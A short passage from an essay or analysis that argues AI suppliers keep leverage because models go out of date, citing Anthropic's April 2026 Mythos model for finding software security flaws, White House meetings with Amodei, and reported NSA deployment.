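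The difference that helps suppliers most is that models go out of date. Galston could not withdraw his thesis, nor Wiener his published mathematics. Anthropic cannot recall a model it has delivered either, but it releases a better one every few months, and the customer has to ask for it. In April 2026, with the lawsuits under way, the company announced Mythos, a model that was good at finding security flaws in software. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.
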